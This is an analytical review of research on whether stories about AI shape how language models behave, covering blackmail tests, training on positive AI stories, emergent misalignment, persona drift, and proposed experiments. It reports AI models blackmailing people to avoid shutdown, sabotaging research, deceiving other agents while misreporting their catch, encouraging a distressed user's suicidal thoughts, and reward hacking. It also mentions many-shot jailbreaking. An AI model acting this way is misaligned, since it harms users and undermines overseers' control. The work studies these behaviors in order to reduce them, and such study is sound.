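The reasoning that models wrote before blackmailing someone doesn't settle the question either. One model, whose instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests, argued that a shutdown would end its ability to do so, called blackmail an "ethical gray area" and decided that the stakes were high enough to justify it. The model may have been reasoning from its goal, but an AI character in a thriller would say much the same.

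### Training on stories about good AIs

To test the story explanation more directly, Kutasov and colleagues tried to change what a model expects of AIs. They gave a base model Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave, and had it write stories about a superintelligent AI that follows the constitution. The stories were clearly fictional, and the researchers did not aim them at blackmail or the other temptations in the tests. They trained a second base model on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on ordinary chats. It misbehaved significantly less than a model trained only on the chats.

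Stories in which AIs don't scheme could make a model less likely to predict scheming in a drama, even if it still identifies the text as a drama. In the invented thriller example, if AIs schemed in 20 percent of thrillers instead of 60 percent, the predicted chance of scheming after three dramatic details would fall from 52 percent to 17 percent.

Larger collections had larger effects. When the researchers combined documents about the constitution with many positive stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, and it was still falling when the collection reached 350 million tokens. The documents imitated ordinary web text, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. After reinforcement learning, models trained on constitution documents still behaved better than a model that wasn't.

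The researchers also wrote roughly 12,000 stories in which an AI shows good "mental health" by setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations. A narrator describes the AI's thoughts and feelings, and many of the stories are simply about a hard conversation with a user. Adding these stories to the other documents cut misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content mattered, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

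### Advice works without a story

A purely fictional explanation has trouble with the most efficient training data in the same study, which contained no stories. Kutasov and colleagues compared several sets of chat transcripts on Claude Sonnet 4. The last column is the average rate of misbehavior in three scenarios, in which the AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

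| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| The AI resists temptations similar to those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better reasoning about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| The AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

In one of the advice transcripts, a security architect for a power grid asks how much automated defenses should be allowed to do without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number, discusses the risks on both sides and suggests ways to speed up approval without giving the software more authority. Nobody threatens Claude, and it has no opportunity to betray anyone.

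The quality of the answers was crucial. Claude drafted each answer and then revised it to fit the constitution. When the researchers skipped the revision, the trained model misbehaved 19 percent of the time, barely less than with no additional training. Good examples without good reasons also did little, as the second row of the table shows. The persona selection model can explain why the advice worked, since thoughtful answers are evidence of an Assistant with good values. The trained model may also have learned to reason better about ethics. Neither explanation requires the model to think it is in a story.

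This makes the results with positive stories harder to interpret. The stories portrayed good AIs, but they also explained the characters' reasons and taught the values in the constitution. Separating these effects would have required stories with the same values and reasons but only human characters, or essays with the same content and no characters.

Anthropic reports that no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward has blackmailed people in the test. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 trained on scenarios built like the test, which partly explains their results. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those scenarios. Opus 4.5 and later models did not train on those scenarios, so their scores are better evidence that the other methods generalize.

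### Varying what a model reads about AI

Training a nearly finished model on good text cannot show how the original text affected it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came closer by training four models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is small by current standards. The first model used ordinary web text, and the second used the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two used the ordinary text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

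The test had 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one, the model has to design its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. Claude Opus 4.5 had written the questions from articles and a textbook about AI safety. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions. The table shows how often each version chose the bad option, in percent. The last column gives the results after post-training, when the prompt told the model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant:

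| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Documents about bad AIs added | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Documents about good AIs added | 9 | 6 | 9 |

The documents about good AIs had by far the largest effect. The effect extended beyond the situations the documents described, since scores on the textbook questions fell just as sharply. It also persisted after post-training, although that training included no reinforcement learning, and its safety examples were mostly about harmful requests and toxic language, not AIs that deceive people.

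The figures for bad AIs are harder to interpret, because a model choosing at random would pick the bad option half the time. A score of 45 or 51 percent may mean that a small model had hardly any preference, not that it had learned to play a villain. Timing also mattered. When Tice and colleagues added the documents about bad AIs only in the last 9 percent of training, the model chose the bad option on 67 percent of the article questions, and when they added them only in the last 1 percent, it did so on 74 percent. After post-training, these two models still scored 42 and 43 percent, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. These results are much better evidence that training on documents about misbehaving AIs can make a model choose misbehavior.

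Yet the model given text about bad AIs throughout its training behaved better after post-training than the one given ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later training to target. If so, removing all text about evil AIs from the training data might be unwise, even if that text does harm.

Tice and colleagues later trained all four versions on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and all four then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The documents about good AIs offered no meaningful protection. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar failure with a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, which was trained on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) as compatible with good values. The model still became more broadly misaligned when it learned to reward-hack.

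### How much of the text was fiction?

*Alignment Pretraining* did not separate stories from other writing in either its filter or its main synthetic documents. The filter removed 9.3 percent of the documents in the main training stage, including any that named a leading AI company, used a term such as "large language model", or mentioned something like a robot together with a negative word such as "kills". Only 32 of its 685 search terms were names of fictional AIs such as HAL 9000 and Skynet. It also removed nonfiction, such as a news report about a public discussion of AI ethics at the US Department of Defense. The drop from 45 to 31 percent therefore shows that text about AI affects how models act, but it can't be attributed to science fiction in particular.

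The synthetic documents also mixed science fiction and plot summaries with research papers, news articles and textbook chapters. Tice and colleagues tested fiction separately in two smaller experiments. One used 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a good AI. *Huckleberry Finn*, for example, gained a cheerful and loyal AI companion. In the other, they used 28,872 stories about a virtuous being with an unfamiliar name, then told the model it was that being.

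Both kinds of story worked much less well than the main synthetic documents. The second kind produced a lower score than ordinary web text, but the model had also trained on filtered text, which lowered scores by itself. Tice and colleagues think that fiction may contain too little about what the AI does, because so many words go to scenery, plot and other characters. Their main documents also closely resembled the test questions, with about 2,800 documents for each article question. A small model may not be able to generalize from a story about a kind companion on a raft to a decision about its own successor.

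Anthropic's 14 million tokens of stories helped Claude, so it is puzzling that 881 million tokens of rewritten novels did little. Anthropic's stories were about superintelligent AIs and followed a detailed account of good conduct, its models were much more capable, and the tests were different. No one seems to have varied these factors one at a time, and no other laboratory seems to have repeated Anthropic's story experiments.

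### Should we blame science fiction?

Anthropic made the strongest version of the claim on social media. In a post quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, it traced Claude's blackmail threats to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That description covers safety researchers' warnings as well as novels, but headlines such as Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) focused on fiction.

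Some accounts also made the evidence sound more direct than it was. The Next Web wrote that Anthropic's training stories put AIs in the same kinds of scenario as the test, but the researchers had avoided targeting those scenarios. IFLScience described the experiment with names as a test of blackmail, though it was about sabotaging research. The Next Web reasonably called the explanation plausible but doubted that it was complete.

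The weakest step in the argument is inferring that stories about evil AIs caused the blackmail because stories about good AIs improved the model's behavior. Stories about good AIs could help even if the model had learned to blackmail from accounts of human blackmailers. To test the claim about science fiction, researchers would have to remove only the stories about evil AIs from the original training text, train a model capable enough to take the blackmail test, and see whether it blackmailed people less.

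The artificial blackmail test combines an affair, a shutdown and an AI with access to the emails, much as a thriller would. If the models misbehaved because of this resemblance, they should blackmail less often in an ordinary office with fewer dramatic coincidences. The test would then exaggerate the danger in everyday use, but a real crisis could still resemble a thriller enough to prompt the same behavior.

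Later work suggests that stories without AI characters may also change how models act. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories with only human characters, in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of the stories, the adviser is helpful until the other person insults them, and then gives subtly harmful advice. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. A version trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9 percent of conversations with rude users.

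Stories also passed on attitudes that no character stated. In some, only a helpful adviser's body language hinted at a dislike of spreadsheets. After these stories, another model, Kimi-K2.6, chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional support task 16 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent after neutral stories. This supports Kutasov and colleagues' view that a narrator's description of a character's inner life can affect an assistant.

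When stories gave helpful and dismissive people different quirks, the assistant picked up the helpful people's quirk in about 50 percent of conversations and the dismissive people's in about 10 percent. In preliminary tests, AI characters did not have significantly more influence than human ones. If this also holds for ordinary training, novels about treacherous humans may contribute as much to a model's bad behavior as novels about treacherous computers. But these models were trained on a concentrated set of very similar stories. When the researchers mixed the stories into text more like ordinary training data, a base model picked up much less from them.

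Documents that describe only people can make a model more deceptive than documents about bad AIs do. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on different texts and had each share a simulated lake with four untrained copies. The agents could fish for 12 months if none of them took too much. All five groups made up only of untrained copies lasted the full year. One copy was trained on documents saying that people mostly use AI to exploit others. It planned to mislead the other agents in every run, and none of its 15 groups lasted the year. Another copy, trained on Tice and colleagues' documents about bad AIs, hardly ever planned to deceive anyone, and five of its 15 groups lasted the year.

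The documents about bad AIs apparently did some harm, since 14 of 15 groups survived when the trained copy's documents were instead about users who wanted to help others. But training on the documents about bad AIs did not turn the copy into the schemer we would expect from the story explanation. It often took too many fish while describing its catch as cooperative.

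## Does plot structure move the persona, or only the type of character?

Experiments that add stories to a model's training show that reading about characters can change how a model acts. They don't show whether a model also follows where a plot is heading. Character knowledge and plot knowledge predict different changes of persona:

| | If the model copies a type of character | If the model follows a plot |
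|---|---|---|
| Timing | As soon as the text suggests another character strongly enough | Near a turning point, after a stretch in which the old persona holds |
| Direction | Toward whichever character fits the text | Toward where the story is going, which could be betrayal, reform or reconciliation |
| Trigger | A name, a role or a revealing act | An event that matters because of what came before it |
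| Effect of shuffling earlier events | Small | Large |

### Villains without a plot

Much of the evidence for the character reading comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing makes it behave badly in general. In the original experiment, models learned to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, and then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated it with four model families. They asked each model eight open-ended questions 30 times, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 (misaligned) to 100 (aligned):

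| Model | Before this training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93 | 94 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 96 | 68 |
| Qwen3 | 93 | 82 | 61 |
| Qwen3.5 | 89 | 84 | 54 |

Secure code also lowered the Qwen models' scores, so the security holes don't account for their whole decline. The holes do seem to account for the whole decline in the two GPT models' scores.

The persona selection model predicts this result, because the insecure code makes the Assistant seem malicious. The best support for that explanation is that the model learns to write insecure code without becoming broadly misaligned if the user in each training example explicitly asks for it. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying. They also cite work on GPT-4o that found a pattern of internal activity that strongly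 influences emergent misalignment. The same pattern appears when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters.

None of this requires a plot, since each training example stands alone. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly attributes emergent misalignment to character dispositions that carry over from one situation to another.

Costa and Vicente think that training on insecure code may also damage a model's ability to portray distinct characters, as well as making the Assistant darker. They had the models answer a questionnaire about morality while playing 100 different people. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose the lowest or highest rating 73 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent before training and 48 percent after training on secure code. It also gave less consistent answers when it played the same person repeatedly.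 Its general knowledge had not detectably declined.

In a more colorful example, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants and wrote the start of its private reasoning, including an unfinished sentence about being careful not to reveal "my secret goal of". The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a standard example in discussions of AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged this goal, and think the model drew on familiar AI characters.

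That is probably right, but the researchers had already written that the Assistant had a secret goal, so the model only had to supply one. The example shows which secret a model expects an AI to have, but it is little evidence of whether the AI would have a secret without that prompt. Marks and colleagues add that assistants early in post-training sometimes express a desire to take over the world to make paperclips, which is harder to attribute to a single prompt. In either case, the model has adopted a stock character's motive. The goal appeared in the first reply, with no story leading up to it.

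### The Terminator in 1984

A result from December 2025 looks more like a plot twist. Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the goals of the good Terminator, who protects people in *Terminator 2* and later films. When the prompt said that the year was 1984, the year in which the first film is set, the model sometimes adopted the goals of that film's bad Terminator, who comes to kill. The training data never paired 1984 with bad behavior. If training only made the words in the examples and their near-synonyms more likely, the model should have moved toward "defend" rather than "kill".

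One of the researchers later pointed out that the films also support the opposite inference. In *Terminator Genisys*, a good Terminator called Pops has protected Sarah Connor since 1973 and is still protecting her in 1984. The training data included his statement about this, so careful reasoning from the examples could have led the model to protect her in 1984 too. It sometimes took the villain's role instead, perhaps simply because people have written much more about the first film.

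The reversal depends on knowledge of stories but doesn't seem to require knowledge of plot. The good and bad Terminators are different robots played by the same actor, and the year indicates which one is meant. Nothing in the conversation turns one into the other. If the model had treated the series as one plot, the change from villain to protector would have been a story of reform.

Another experiment by Betley and colleagues shows that a model can learn this kind of lookup without any plot. They trained it to act like different US presidents in response to strings of digits that hid the president's number at a fixed position. For example, "57201609" prompted it to act like the sixteenth president, Abraham Lincoln. In some training runs, the model also acted like presidents whose strings were not in its training data. It had learned to use a number to select a character, and "1984" could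 work the same way.

Betley and colleagues also use characters and settings to explain a third experiment. After training on 208 examples of outdated bird names, GPT-4.1 behaved as if it lived in the nineteenth century, and said that the United States had 38 states. Their explanation uses Bayes' rule. A modern assistant would hardly ever give only outdated names, so the training makes that persona less likely. The examples fit a speaker from the nineteenth century, but they fit a modern speaker who becomes old-fashioned only when asked about birds just as well. The model favors the nineteenth-century speaker because the text it was trained on earlier includes many such speakers and presumably none of the other kind.

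The Terminator result still matters for trope theories because it shows that a model trained only on good behavior can switch to the opposite on a cue, like the hidden villain in Nardo's later argument, who waits for a particular phrase. But both the villain and his date come from the films, and an ordinary office assistant has no famous evil double associated with a particular year.

### Where long conversations lead

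Persona drift is a model's departure from its usual or assigned persona over the course of a conversation. To measure it, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, recorded three models' internal activity while the models played up to 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost and a bard. They then calculated a direction that separates the default Assistant from the other roles:

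```
Assistant Axis = average activity as the Assistant
               − average activity across the other roles
```

A reply's position on this axis indicates how Assistant-like the model is at that moment. Other models played the users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it when users discussed emotional problems or the nature of AI. By the end of one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B was encouraging suicidal thoughts.

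The user's latest message predicted 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. How far the model moves also depends on the previous message, which this calculation left out. If two messages in a row are similar, the second will hardly move the model. The low second figure therefore doesn't mean that the movement was random.

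A model that followed a plot would have to respond to more than the latest message. Some of the unexplained variation could come from the model responding to earlier messages, and users' messages also depend on the conversation so far. Researchers could test for an effect of plot by adding the earlier messages to the calculation, first in their real order and then shuffled. The published curves also average many conversations, so they would hide sudden changes that came at different turns.

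The end of the axis farthest from the Assistant has ghosts, hermits and bards rather than the Assistant's moral opposite, and pushing Llama or Gemma a long way in that direction produces mystical, poetic prose. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, though the demon answers more harmful requests. Some of the traits at that end, such as "subversive" and "dramatic", would suit a villain. Distance from the Assistant correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with harmful answers on the next turn, so leaving the default persona makes bad behavior more likely but doesn't always lead to it.

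When a model starts out as a villain, it tends to drift back to the Assistant. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) assigned seven models characters such as HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, and kept each conversation going for more than 100 rounds. The models' answers gradually became more like those of a model with no assigned character, especially when users asked for practical help. The models also refused more harmful requests as the conversation went on. If story tropes brought out the villain in long conversations, we would expect the opposite.

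These conversations were unlikely to form a plot, however, because the users' questions came from a fixed list in random order. A request for a shortbread recipe could follow one about a trip to Lyon. The fading may also have a simpler explanation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes earlier work in which models departed from their instructions within eight rounds, perhaps because the instructions received less attention as the conversation grew.

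Without a human user, models drift in other directions. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When both debaters were copies of one model, their replies gradually moved toward a style typical of that model, whatever the topic. This also happened when the copies weren't assigned opposite sides. All these models were presumably trained on many of the same stories, so shared plots can't easily explain why different models drift toward different styles. Differences in the rest of their training are a likelier cause.

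Ko and Geiping also describe the best-known case of this kind, which Anthropic called "spiritual bliss". In more than 90 percent of open-ended conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the copies discussed philosophy, then thanked each other, and finally exchanged almost nothing but symbols. The stages come in order, as in a plot, but there is no conflict to resolve. One proposed explanation is that each copy replied slightly more warmly than the other had, and the effect built up.

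### Sudden reversals

Models can also reverse themselves within a few turns. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers from false ones. They then replayed to the model a conversation in which an AI comes to claim that it is conscious. Afterward, true and false answers to questions about the model's consciousness had switched sides along this direction. The model's accuracy on these questions had fallen from 86 to 36 percent, while its accuracy on general facts had fallen only from 99 to 95 percent.

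These flips depended on the role the model was playing, not the stage of the conversation. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the answers switched sides each time the speaker changed. A story attributed to the model, in which a language model with the same name gains consciousness, had a much weaker effect. Writing about a character therefore seems to affect a model less than speaking as one. But the researchers measured how the model represented answers, and used only a few conversations and stories, so we can't tell whether its behavior would follow the same pattern.

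A late, sudden betrayal would not by itself be evidence that a plot caused it. Bigelow and colleagues' S-shaped curve also rises steeply, though their prompts contained no plot. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) gives a formula for how many good outputs a model will produce before it tips into bad ones. The formula is based on how the conversation and the possible outputs compete for the model's attention, and includes no turning points or broken promises. Its predictions agreed with the tipping points observed in 18 combinations of model and prompt. Adding text that resembles the bad output makes the model tip sooner.

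*The Storyteller in the Model* (Rigby, Saremi and colleagues, 2026) argues that plots contribute to drift. According to this review, models absorb arcs of tension and resolution from human writing, and these arcs influence long conversations more than short ones. It presents many-shot jailbreaking as the most direct evidence. In this attack, a user fills the prompt with examples of a model answering forbidden questions. More examples make the attack more effective, but a list of examples has no arc. The review also concedes that post-training changes models so much that it is hard to attribute drift to storytelling conventions.

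### When the story outweighs the persona

Games provide the strongest evidence that stories affect a model's conduct more than an assigned character does. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) built three investigation games with the same four stages and the same choices: reading documents, talking to people, running tests and moving around. The model had to find the source of a disease on an island in one game, fix a computer fault in another, and solve a diamond theft in a Victorian mansion in the third. Three models played each game with ten personas, such as one that likes to learn through conversation, for 1,890 sessions in total.

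The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation as the persona did in how often models read, talked and ran tests. Models talked most in the medical game, read most in the computer game and ran the most tests in the mansion. These habits often didn't help. In the medical game, for example, two of the three models succeeded less often when they talked more.

This result is a problem for the view that describing a character in the prompt is enough to control a model. It is weaker evidence against the view that the type of character shifts the persona, because the model's role changed along with the story, from student investigator to support engineer to detective, and a model may expect detectives to run tests. The personas were also mild, and a treacherous one might have made more difference. All three games went through the same stages in the same order, so the experiment varied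 the setting but not the plot structure.

A smaller experiment comes closer to showing that a model can influence events as well as a character's lines. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to toss a coin. Heads meant a task Claude likes, calculating the odds of a dice roll, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across many such messages, its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

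One explanation is that post-training taught the model to predict situations that turn out as the Assistant would prefer. Another is that the Assistant's preferences influence whatever the model writes. If this is a plot, it removes a temptation for the Assistant, whereas the corruption plots that worry Marks and colleagues would introduce one.

### How to separate plot from character

In *Misgeneralization of Fictional Training Data as a Contributor to Misalignment*, a LessWrong post, Keavney proposed a test of the story explanation. A model reads either a dramatic or a mundane description of an AI that is about to be replaced by one with different values. The model then either writes a science fiction story about what follows or predicts what would really happen, and researchers count how often the AI in the answer misbehaves. If dramatic wording produced more misbehavior even in the realistic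 predictions, the conventions of fiction would be influencing the model when it isn't writing fiction.

Keavney later ran a preliminary version with ChatGPT and Claude. The proposal acknowledges that such a test can't be conclusive, because the model only describes what another AI would do. The model might also predict blackmail because it has read about Anthropic's experiments, rather than because of any novel. The design varies the style of the description and the type of text requested, so a positive result could come from knowledge of either characters or plots.

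A cleaner test would keep the character and the stakes the same and change only the position in the plot. Suppose an AI agent manages a company's files. In every version it has the same instructions, the same record of helpful work and the same final opportunity, which is to keep a secret copy of files it has been told to delete. Before that, it reads ten emails about the company's troubles. The researchers could change its place in the story in two ways:

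- **By label.** The emails come from an archive marked either "part 2 of 12" or "part 11 of 12", and every other word is the same.
- **By order.** The same ten emails either build up to a disaster or start with it and grow calmer. The last three are identical in both versions, so the most recent text can't explain a difference.

The facts at the end must be the same whichever order the events come in, so the events could be a lost client and a successful product launch, but not a quarrel and an apology. Human readers would check that the stakes seemed equal and that the two versions felt like different points in a story. For comparison, other agents would get the same labels on an archive of dull maintenance notes. A last group of agents would have a record of hostility instead of helpfulness, because a plot can also redeem a villain.

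| Comparison | Character knowledge only | Plot knowledge as well |
|---|---|---|
| Early or late label, dramatic emails | No difference | More betrayals with the late label |
| Early or late label, dull notes | No difference | No difference |
| Disaster late or early, same emails | Little difference | More betrayals when it comes late |
| Hostile agent, early or late label | Equally hostile | More likely to reform with the late label |

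Researchers would have to score what the agent did with the files, not what it wrote about them. They would need about 430 runs of each version to reliably detect a rise in betrayals from 5 to 10 percent, spread over many companies and temptations so that no single scenario determined the result.

Nobody seems to have run a test like this. Wang and colleagues' mansion game might be a convenient place to start, since researchers could change only how far the mystery seems to have progressed and keep the detective, suspects and choices the same.
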